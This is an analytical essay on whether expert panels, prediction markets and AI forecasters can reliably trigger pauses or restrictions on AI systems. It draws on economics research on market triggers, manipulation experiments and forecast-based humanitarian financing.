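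Getting estimates from even a small panel takes a lot of work. SaferAI's researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They then discussed the answers and gave a second round of estimates.

For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. All five were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared many errors.

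On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities in the formula are each 70% too low, the result is 91% too low even when every probability is right. Murray and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

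The table shows how errors build up when a model multiplies its estimates. Errors in the same direction multiply in full, while independent errors partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low.

| Typical error in each estimate | Four estimates, same direction | Ten estimates, same direction | Ten estimates, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 6.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
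| 1.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 58-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 1,024-fold | 9-fold |

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how much an expert can overestimate them, but small errors still compound across steps. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 60% of the time. An expert who estimated 80% for each step would put that figure at 11%.

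The errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who overestimates AI's help with one step will often overestimate it with others. Murray and colleagues allow for this by running the calculation many times and taking every estimate in a run from the same expert. This shows how far apart the experts are, but it can't reveal an error that all of them share. The models also leave out new defences and the safeguards on AI models, both of which could reduce the damage, and they can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

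Some results look wrong. For example, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI of the time would reduce the harm from spying by the most capable state hackers. The researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Even so, splitting the problem into steps shows where experts disagree, which a single probability of catastrophe can't do. It can also identify a step that someone could test, as Active Site tested novices' laboratory skills. A developer could use such a model to decide what to test or defend first, even if its overall estimate was wrong by a factor of ten.

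### Combining answers that are far apart

When a panel is badly split, the method of averaging can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five people put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%. The plain average is 4.3%. Another method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds (the fifth root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 0.38%, less than a tenth of the plain average.

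| Method | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 20% to 40% | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 4.3% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Average of odds | 0.38% | 0.46% | 0.15% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

One alarmed panellist can dominate an average of probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead can let one very confident sceptic dominate, and a single answer of 0% would make the result zero whatever the others said. The median avoids both problems, but it would be the same whether the highest answer was 1% or 99%.

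The best way to combine the forecasts depends on why the panel disagrees. If one of the five is right and we have no idea which, we should average the probabilities, because there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20%. If all five are interpreting the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, averaging the odds lets their errors cancel. On extinction from AI, the tournament's participants seemed to disagree about how the world works, which favours averaging the probabilities if the result will be used to estimate expected harm.

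Published estimates combine experts' answers in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's main figures are medians, while SaferAI's calculation picks an expert at random, with equal chances, for each run, which amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities. A developer that compared the two could mistake a difference in arithmetic for a difference in risk. It could also choose the method that gave the answer it wanted, unless it had committed to one before seeing the forecasts. If the organiser publishes every individual answer, readers can at least calculate the alternatives.

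## Does a forecast stay reliable once an action depends on it?

A forecast that triggers an action can change the event it is about. Suppose an AI model has a 40% chance of causing serious harm if its developer carries on, and a 4% chance if the developer pauses to fix it. A prediction market pays $1 if the harm happens, and the developer has promised to pause whenever the price is 20 cents or more.

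No price for the contract is consistent with the action it leads to. If traders expect no pause, the contract is worth 40 cents, but at that price the developer pauses. If they expect a pause, it is worth 4 cents, but at that price the developer carries on. Prices in between are also inconsistent. At 15 cents the developer would carry on, so the contract would be worth 40 cents, and at 25 cents the developer would pause, so it would be worth 4.

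The price can stay above the trigger only if traders doubt the promise. If they give the pause a probability *q*, the contract is worth 40 − 36*q* cents, so *q* must be about 56% or less for the price to be at least 20 cents. So a developer that always keeps its promises would get a less usable price than one that often breaks them.

Economists found this problem in monetary policy. A central bank might promise to adjust interest rates whenever private inflation forecasts leave its target. If the policy works, the forecasts never leave the target, and the bank has nothing to react to. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of such forecasts typically rules out any equilibrium in which people correctly anticipate the policy. They concluded that a central bank may find private forecasts useful but must ultimately rely on its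 own explicit model of the economy.

### Why an informed trader would stop at 19 cents

A trigger also discourages the best-informed traders from correcting the price. For example, suppose an automated market has a liquidity parameter *b* of $1,000 and a price of 10%, and one trader has learned that the chance of harm without a pause is 40%. Buying until the price reaches 19% costs about $105 and makes an average profit of $194, because no pause follows. If the trader buys until the price reaches 20%, the developer pauses, the contracts are worth 4 cents each, and the trader loses $85 on average. The trader therefore stops at 19%, and the developer continues with a model that has a 40% chance of causing harm.

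The developer could lower the trigger to 15%, but then the trader would stop at 14%. Someone who had already bet against the harm would want to push the price past the trigger, since a pause makes that bet safer. The final price could depend mostly on which of them traded last.

Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) found a similar effect in a model where an authority watches a market before deciding whether to step in. Intervention makes investors' bad news less valuable, so they avoid the large trades that would reveal it. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) uses another model to show that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices.

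### Bank bonds with a market trigger

The closest real proposal to a pause triggered by a price comes from banking. Contingent capital is bank debt that automatically turns into shares when a trigger is crossed, which strengthens the bank when it is weak. Many proposals from around the 2008 financial crisis used the bank's share price as the trigger.

Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, gives an example of a bank that has one share and owes a debt of 1. If the share price is 1.5 or less, the debt converts into half a share. Suppose the bank's assets are worth 2.4. Without conversion, the share is worth 1.4, which triggers conversion. With conversion, the debt is gone and the one and a half shares are worth 1.6 each, which is above the trigger. As with the pause, no price is consistent with the decision it leads to.

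If the debt converts into a whole share instead, the problem is that more than one share price is possible, because traders' expectations are self-fulfilling. For a bank worth 2.8, traders who expect conversion will price the share at 1.4, which triggers it. If they expect no conversion, they will price it at 1.8, which doesn't trigger it.

An AI developer could run into this second problem with a market on whether a launch will be late. Suppose the chance of a delay is 10% without a review and 60% with one, and the developer orders a review whenever the market price reaches 30%. Prices of 10% and 60% would both be accurate, because the price determines whether the review happens. A rumour could therefore move the market from one to the other without any news about the model.

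Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, argued that bonds with a market trigger do not in general have a single equilibrium price. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in a theorem in the published version and showed that a single equilibrium can exist under a wider range of terms, including some that penalise shareholders. Their result makes the problem of multiple equilibrium prices look less serious. It is less reassuring about a pause triggered by a forecast price, because a pause that works pushes the price back across the trigger.

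Prescott also summarises laboratory experiments that he ran with Douglas Davis and Oleg Korenok. Their subjects traded an asset whose value changed abruptly if its price crossed a trigger, rising in some sessions and falling in others. In both kinds of session, prices strayed from the asset's underlying value, and the trigger often went off when it shouldn't have. For some underlying values, these errors occurred more than half the time. In the sessions where the value fell, the errors occurred mostly when the underlying value was just above the trigger, which Prescott thinks may be tolerable.

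### Ways to make the price consistent

One remedy is to respond gradually. Suppose the developer does nothing at a price of 10%, pauses fully at 20%, and steadily strengthens its response in between. For the model with a 40% chance of harm, the price would settle at 16.5%. At that price, the developer's response is about 65% as strong as a full pause, which leaves a 16.5% chance of harm. The price now matches the risk, but the risk is still four times what it would be with a full pause.

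The developer could get close to a full pause by responding at much lower prices, for example by starting to respond at 4 cents and pausing fully at 5 cents. The chance of harm would fall to about 5%. But models whose chance of harm without a pause was anywhere from 5% to 40% would all be priced between 4.2 and 5 cents. Dubach found a median spread of 18% for Polymarket contracts under 10 cents. On a 5-cent contract that is 0.9 cents, about as wide as the whole range, so nobody could reliably tell these models apart by their prices.

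The developer could also use its own judgement instead of a fixed rule. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) uses the example of a board deciding whether to replace a chief executive. A moderate share price could mean that the chief executive is bad and investors expect a replacement, or that the chief executive is not bad enough to replace. The board can tell which is true only if it already knows something about the chief executive.

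If a pause always cuts the danger by nine-tenths, a price of 4% could mean a 4% danger with no pause expected or a 40% danger with one. If the developer wants to pause at dangers of 20% or more, the closest two dangers that would produce the same price but require different decisions are 2% and 20%. To always tell them apart, its own estimate must be within nine percentage points of the truth. Even assuming that traders know the truth perfectly, Bond and colleagues find that a decision-maker with moderately precise information may intervene too much or too little, and one with imprecise information can't learn what it needs from the price.

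This makes market prices least useful for dangers that a developer's own tests can't measure, which is where the developer most wants help. An internal market is weaker still if its traders are the same employees who advise the person deciding, because that person then has little separate information with which to interpret the price.

Bond and colleagues also suggest opening a second market on whether the decision-maker will act. A harm price of 4 cents would mean a 40% danger if the pause contract traded near $1, and a 4% danger if the pause contract traded near zero. Prescott shows that a trigger using both prices can have exactly one equilibrium. But he and his colleagues did not test such a fixed trigger in the laboratory, and it would be easy to abuse in a thin market, because someone could buy enough pause contracts to trigger the pause and then collect the winnings.

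### Refunded bets

A conditional forecast seems to avoid the circularity. The developer asks for the probability of harm if it does not pause, which is 40% whether or not it then pauses. The organiser of a market on this question refunds all bets if the developer pauses.

The refund creates a new problem by removing the reward for a correct warning. The table shows a trader's average profit in a market with *b* = $1,000, if the developer pauses at 20% and the trader makes the last trade before the developer decides.

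| Trader moves the price | True chance of harm without a pause | Does the developer pause? | Average result with refunds | Average result if all bets counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 25% | 40% | Yes | $0 | Gains $257 |
| From 10% to 25% | 10% | Yes | $0 | Loses $72 |
| From 25% to 10% | 40% | No | Loses $257 | Loses $257 |
| From 25% to 10% | 10% | No | Gains $72 | Gains $72 |

(The last column assumes that the price has no effect on what the developer does.)

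*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades in a cancelled market have no financial effect on the trader, so manipulating such a market can be free. If the market is cancelled, someone who spent a month finding out that a model is dangerous earns nothing for raising the alarm, and a false alarm costs nothing.

Traders would still have a reason to correct false alarms, because they can profit by pushing a price that is too high below 20%, where their bets count. They have less reason to correct false reassurance. If the price is too low, they can profit by raising it to 19% but no further, because a higher price would cause a pause and their bets would be refunded.

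Members of an expert panel don't bet, so they can answer the conditional question without this distortion. But they can slant their answers to get the decision they want. Suppose a rule requires a pause when the average of ten estimates reaches 20%, and all ten members believe the risk is 22%. One member who opposes the pause can prevent it by answering 0%, which lowers the average to 19.8%.

### What a release reveals about a model

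Even an accurate conditional price may not give a developer the probability it needs. The blogger Dynomight explains why in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional markets. The price gives the probability of an outcome if we observe an action, but a decision-maker needs the probability if they take the action. These can differ because the action is also evidence about the situation. For example, a US no-fly zone over Ukraine could raise the risk of nuclear war directly, but it would also be evidence that the president was inclined to take other risks.

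A developer's decision to release a model is informative in the same way. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, with a 20% chance of causing harm if released, and the rest have a 1% chance. The developer's private tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones, and the developer holds those back. About one in eleven released models is then dangerous, and the average chance of harm from a released model is 2.7%.

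Traders who know all this but can't see the test results will price "harm if released" at 2.7%, which is the correct conditional probability. The price is low because traders expect the developer to use the tests to decide what to release. If the developer took the low price as a reason to skip the tests and release everything, the average chance of harm would be 10.5%.

Dynomight gives a counterexample to the idea that promising to do whatever the market recommends would solve this. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). Each coin has its own market. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other.

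Coin A is the slightly better choice, but traders should be willing to pay more for coin B. If they learn before the market closes that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and they will win. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser won't flip it, and they will get their money back. Someone who pays 90 cents for B can therefore expect to either gain 10 cents or lose nothing.

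Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, in which the organiser revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders priced coin B far above coin A even though everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. After the reveal, the prices were right by the close.

Hanson agrees that these prices were biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. In his view, the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before the decision. He suggests announcing the timing of the decision just before it happens and letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

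Dynomight is less hopeful and offers a proof that no payout formula can fix the problem if bets are cancelled below some price. Two people who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases expect the same payout from any bet, so no formula can make their bets reveal the disagreement.

Hanson's remedies would be hard to apply at an AI developer. Test results keep arriving until the day of a release, and confidentiality rules may stop the people who have seen them from trading. An internal market could let those people trade, but because of the refund they would still earn nothing for a correct warning.

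### Why every option must stay possible

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out what it would take to reward honest forecasts of every option. They consider a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. An honest expert will earn nothing, because the manager will hire B and refund the bets on A. The expert can profit by pushing B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the bets on A stand.

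Chen and colleagues prove that to reward honest forecasts in such a market, the decision-maker must leave every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say. Their simplest design chooses at random, with the better options more likely, and divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager hires A only 5% of the time, bets on A pay 20 times as much when that happens. An expert then expects the same reward for improving either forecast and has no reason to influence the choice. (This assumes that experts are risk-neutral and consider each report separately. Someone who trades repeatedly may still try to mislead others.)

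To keep traders' forecasts honest, the developer would occasionally have to go ahead with the model that has a 40% chance of harm, despite believing the warning. Doing so 1% of the time would raise the chance of harm from 4% to 4.36%. If the harm were an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, that would add 360 expected deaths for one decision.

A smaller chance of going ahead would reduce expected deaths but increase the sponsor's possible loss. An ordinary market with *b* = $1,000 that opens at 10% can cost its sponsor at most about $2,300 if the harm happens. If the developer goes ahead 1% of the time, the payments are 100 times as large and the sponsor could lose $230,000. At 0.01%, the extra risk falls to 3.6 expected deaths, but the sponsor could lose $23 million.

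Traders would also have to believe that the developer would follow the random draw. A company that announced a 40% risk of disaster and then released the model because of the draw would face enormous pressure to stop, probably from the government as well as its own staff. If traders expected it to give in, they would again expect refunds and lose their incentive to be honest.

Hanson suggests a less expensive way to randomise decisions in *Decision Selection Bias*. An organisation that uses markets to approve changes could randomly reject about 5% of those it would otherwise accept. An AI developer could likewise hold back one in 20 of the models it was about to release, which would be costly but not dangerous. This should produce good estimates of what happens when the developer holds a model back. But Hanson notes that the estimates for changes that go ahead can still be biased, and here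 those include the estimates of a release's risk.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that random choice forces people to take actions they expect to be worse, and proposes having experts forecast a proxy. For an AI model, traders could bet on whether outside testers will get past its safeguards within 60 days. The tests can go ahead whether or not the developer pauses, provided it gives the testers the same version of the model, so no bets have to be refunded. The developer still has to judge how much a successful attack in testing would raise the chance of real harm, because the market price doesn't measure that.

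### How much does it cost to push a price?

Once a decision depends on a price, some people will care more about the decision than about their bet. Suppose an automated market has *b* = $1,000 and a price of 25%, which is the true probability of harm without a pause. To push the price down to 9%, a trader has to spend about $1,020 on No contracts. They lose it all if the harm happens and make $193 if it doesn't, so their average loss is about $110 if nobody corrects the price. A developer could easily lose more than that from an hour's delay to a major release.

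A threshold makes manipulation cheaper still, because the price only has to cross it.

| Price pushed from 25% to | Stake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | $228 | $8 |
| 15% | $511 | $34 |
| 9% | $1,022 | $110 |

If the developer pauses at 20%, the trade in the first row is enough to prevent a pause, at an average loss of $8. A rival that wanted the developer to pause could raise the price from 15% to 20% by staking $61, the most it could lose.

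A bigger subsidy would raise these costs, but it would be expensive. To make the push from 25% to 19.9% cost an average of $1 million, *b* would have to be about $130 million, and a sponsor who opened the market at 25% could lose up to $180 million. The main protection therefore has to come from other traders who notice the wrong price and bet against it.

### Evidence that manipulation fails

In the example, whoever moves the price back from 9% to 25% gains the $110 that the manipulator loses. Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* and find that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. The more uncertain other traders are about the manipulator's target price, the more they can earn from good information, so more of them gather it. If the target is high or low on average, traders allow for that bias and it doesn't affect the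 price.

A thin market on an unreleased model may have no traders who can get that information, and few people would look for it to earn a share of $110.

The historical record supports the optimists. The economists Rhode and Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate political betting markets, including American ones in the early 20th century. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) quotes their conclusion that prices moved measurably at first in almost every attack, but "these movements were quickly reversed". Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets of their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential election. At racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

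Elections and horse races attract many people who have firm opinions about the right price. Historical cases also have no control group, so we can't be sure where the price would have gone without the attack.

In early laboratory studies, manipulators did little damage to forecast accuracy. Hanson and colleagues paid some traders more when the price was higher, but the other traders knew this and allowed for it. In another experiment, manipulators earned a bonus for misleading people watching the market, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. But in both experiments the manipulators lost their own money on bad trades, which limited how hard they tried to move prices.

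### Evidence that manipulation works

Deck and colleagues removed that limit. Eight traders bet on an asset that would be worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. A separate group of forecasters watched the market and invested according to how likely they thought each outcome was. In one session, 16 of the 20 rounds also included a manipulator, who knew what the asset would be worth and had a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome.

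In the two sessions without manipulators, the correlations between average prices and the best estimate from all the clues were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so prices were useless as a guide. Offers not yet accepted still contained some information, since the manipulators mostly influenced completed trades.

Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each kind, so we can't infer from their result how often manipulation would succeed elsewhere. But the incentives are realistic for an AI safety market. A developer whose release depended on a price would care far more about the decision than a few thousand dollars in bets, and could easily supply a third of the money in a thin market.

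The Manifold experiment mentioned earlier gives the best evidence from quiet markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) chose 817 markets, many of them about AI, and randomly pushed each price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. Because the assignment was random, any later gap between the raised and lowered markets must come from the trades.

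| Time since the trade | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid a quarter of the change in the first week but only a little more over the next three. After a week, they had undone 33% of the change in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the rest, probably because Metaculus gave them another forecast to check the price against. Few markets were on both sites, so this last difference could be due to chance.

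Manifold's currency was play money that users could donate to charity, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of its markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the effect was still visible six days later, when the data for the full sample ended.

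These results probably understate the problem for the thinnest markets, because the main experiment left out markets with fewer than ten traders. But no important decision depended on these prices. If one had, other traders might have watched them more closely.

Small pushes to a price may last because they look plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that other traders might not find a much larger push convincing. If so, a decision based on a threshold is especially vulnerable, since someone can change it by moving the price from 22% to 19% without making the price look odd. Averaging the price over a week would stop a last-minute push, but it wouldn't help much against one that is still three-quarters intact after seven days.

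Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no manipulation occurs. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers used market prices to choose a policy. When they merely suspected manipulation, they trusted accurate prices less and chose worse policies. A safety team that knew somebody could move its market with little money might reasonably ignore a correct warning.

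### Insiders who bet on AI events

Employees who trade on confidential knowledge usually make a market's price more accurate. If insiders were behind the Polymarket bets on OpenAI's December 2025 release, their trades made the price a better guide for everyone else. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets could reveal what staff know, and so keep the public and policymakers informed about what is happening inside AI companies. It suggests subsidising the most important markets.

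The same post warns that some information is dangerous to leak. If traders are betting on whether a company's unreleased model can break a widely used security system, and the probability suddenly rises from 5% to 60%, attackers will learn that the system probably has a weakness just when the people who have to repair it do. Confidentiality rules and the threat of legal action will also discourage some insiders, including those whose information would have served as a warning.

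An insider can also profit by keeping quiet. Suppose an employee finds a flaw that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 40%. In a market with *b* = $1,000, buying until the price reaches 40% would earn the employee about $311 on average, but only if they finish buying before anyone else hears of the flaw. That is too little to tempt most people. If a sponsor raised *b* to $1 million to attract expert traders, the average profit would be about $311,000, and the employee would have a strong reason to trade first and report the flaw later.

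Some employees can also influence the outcome they bet on. Suppose a market puts the chance that a safeguard will be ready by a certain date at 90%, a price that staff optimism about deadlines could easily produce. With *b* = $1,000, an engineer on the project could spend $1,000 on about 2,900 No contracts and make $1,900 if the work finished a day late. The price would fall to 33%. Management would see a correct warning of a delay, but the bet itself would have given the engineer a reason to cause it.

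## How good must a forecast be before it should pause or restrict an AI system?

Even a forecast that nobody has manipulated can be too inaccurate for the decision that depends on it. How accurate it has to be depends on how much is lost by pausing or restricting the system and how much harm that prevents.

People who plan around weather forecasts have a simple rule for this, the cost-loss rule. Suppose a disaster has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Acting costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of the loss. Without action, the expected loss is *pL*. With action, it is *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. Acting is better on average when

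*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion and prevent half the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer should pause if the probability of that catastrophe is above 0.4%. The threshold depends on the cost of the pause, the size of the loss, and the share of the loss that the pause would prevent.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The pause prevents a tenth of the loss | 2% |
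| The pause costs $20 billion | 4% |
| The catastrophe costs $10 trillion | 0.04% |
| Instead of a pause, extra tests cost $20 million and prevent a tenth of the loss | 0.02% |

The share *e* is often the hardest of the three to estimate. A pause to repair a known flaw might prevent most of the harm, but a pause by one developer may prevent little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer that paid for the whole pause but would bear only $50 billion of the catastrophe's losses would not pause until the probability reached 8%.

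Thinly traded forecasts are poor at distinguishing between probabilities near 0.4%. In Parry and colleagues' survey on a large outbreak, the middle half of the answers ranged from far below this threshold to above it, a 200-fold spread. For the split five-person panel in the earlier example, the choice between averaging the probabilities and taking the median would determine whether the developer paused. A one-year market may be no better. If traders can earn 5% elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, they have no reason to bet against an event with a true probability of 0.1% until its price passes 4.9 cents.

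This imprecision alone doesn't justify carrying on. Pausing when the true probability is 0.2% wastes $1 billion on average, but carrying on when it is 3% costs $13 billion. A developer that thinks 0.1% and 3% are equally likely to be right should treat the risk as about 1.6%, and pause.

### When most alarms are false

Many forecasts work like an alarm, which either goes off or doesn't. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models.

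| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only about 30% of the alarms are real, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If 1% of models were dangerous, the share of real alarms would fall to 7%. Catching every dangerous model would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%.

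Whether a 30% chance of danger justifies a halt depends on what a dangerous model might do. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe after an alarm is about 0.3%. That is below the 0.4% threshold, so a $2 billion halt would cost about $500 million more than it saves on average.

A $20 million test would be worth running, though. If it is as accurate as the alarm and its errors are independent of the alarm's, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. About 77% of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 0.77% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is high enough to make the halt worthwhile. Testing first and halting only after a second warning gains about $570 million per alarm, before the cost of the test.

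The test is much less useful if it is prone to the same errors as the alarm, for example because the same employees interpret the same results. The case for testing before halting also weakens as the stakes rise. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the risk after the alarm and before the test would be 3%, and the developer should halt while it runs the test.

### Forecasts that release flood aid

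Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, pointed out that humanitarian agencies regularly overlooked the time between a warning and a disaster, when people could still evacuate or prepare. Agencies now agree in advance on a threshold and on what they will automatically do when a forecast crosses it.

The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is one of the main funders. Reaching a trigger starts an automated payment to projects the fund has already approved, under an agreement that initially lasts two years (CERF, 2024). By November 2025, the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such agreements in 20 countries (CERF, 2025). Chatham House reports that funds of this kind worldwide released $111 million in 2024 and reached 17 million people, though late payments sometimes undermined the early action.

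Nepal's flood scheme has two triggers. The first releases a small part of the money so that agencies can prepare, as the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* describes. The second comes later and releases money for the aid itself. The organisers used past forecasts to check how often the triggers would miss a flood. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* estimated that forecasts would catch about 70% of large floods at the Chatara river station four to seven days ahead. At Chisapani, on the Karnali river, past forecasts had never reached the threshold that early, so the organisers expected that the second trigger might sometimes come without an earlier warning.

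*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the benefits of acting early. The World Food Programme gave households a single payment of $115 in Nepal or $41 in Bangladesh, in some villages within days of the trigger and in others a month or more after the flood peaked. A few weeks after the early payments, households that had received them scored 2.4% higher on an index of food consumption and relied 6.8% less on measures such as cutting back on food. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Most of these differences disappeared once the other villages were paid.

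In Nepal, even the early payments began only on 11 October 2022, three days after the trigger and two days after the Karnali peaked. The trial also couldn't measure the cost of false alarms, because floods followed in both countries and the researchers had chosen all the recipients beforehand.

Acting early helps more when it lets people do something they couldn't do later. Center for Global Development researchers found that households in Bangladesh that received cash before a flood did more to prepare than those that received none, moving people and livestock to safety, and lost fewer animals and crops. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) compares evaluations from several countries. In Mongolia, early payments helped poorer herders avoid large livestock losses in an extreme winter. In Somalia, a lump sum of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses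 in the short term, but three monthly payments of $70 did not.

Some early actions cause large losses if the forecast is wrong. Somali herders who knew about drought forecasts often hesitated to sell animals, because they would take a loss if the rains improved. Halting an AI model for months carries a similar risk. Extra testing, tighter security and early work on safeguards are more like the cash payments, which help a poor household even if no flood comes.

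Flood triggers have other advantages that an AI trigger would lack. River levels show within days whether a forecast was right, and organisers can test a threshold on past floods. Cash payments also don't stop the river from rising, whereas a successful pause can prevent the predicted harm and make the forecast look wrong.

### A tripwire fed by AI forecasters

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes such a trigger for AI. A government agency or outside body would build several forecasting systems from different AI models and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the planned work went ahead. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most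 naturally a pause in developing frontier models while people carried out an extensive audit. Work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The questions would be as exact as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The systems would estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

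Insider access would address one of the main weaknesses of public markets and expert panels, which is that they have to wait for published results. AI forecasters can also answer thousands of questions without needing anyone to bet against them, and update whenever new information arrives. Abaluck would still check them against human forecasters before relying on them, using events that happen often enough to score, such as release dates, benchmark results for unreleased models and minor security incidents.

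Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the pause threshold for separate analysis. He suggests that a headline number could be the highest of the separate risks. This could understate the danger, since ten independent risks of 0.3% add up to about 3%, but the highest is only 0.3%. It could also cause more false alarms. If each of ten estimates has an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake in a given month, there is an 18% chance that at least one will.

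### Are AI forecasters good enough?

Abaluck relies on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI and human forecasters. His June 2026 analysis found that the best AI models had improved and now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap with superforecasters at 0.017 on the Brier score and projected that AI would close it in November 2026.

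AI seems to have matched superforecasters sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of the best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but only 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, which Wilson found could easily be due to chance.

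Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone, although research has found teams do better. One AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

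Copying would be a serious problem for Abaluck's plan. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the forecasters see a recent price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than that price or crowd forecast and that none demonstrably beat it, once the analysis allowed for the number of entries. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, where higher is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9.

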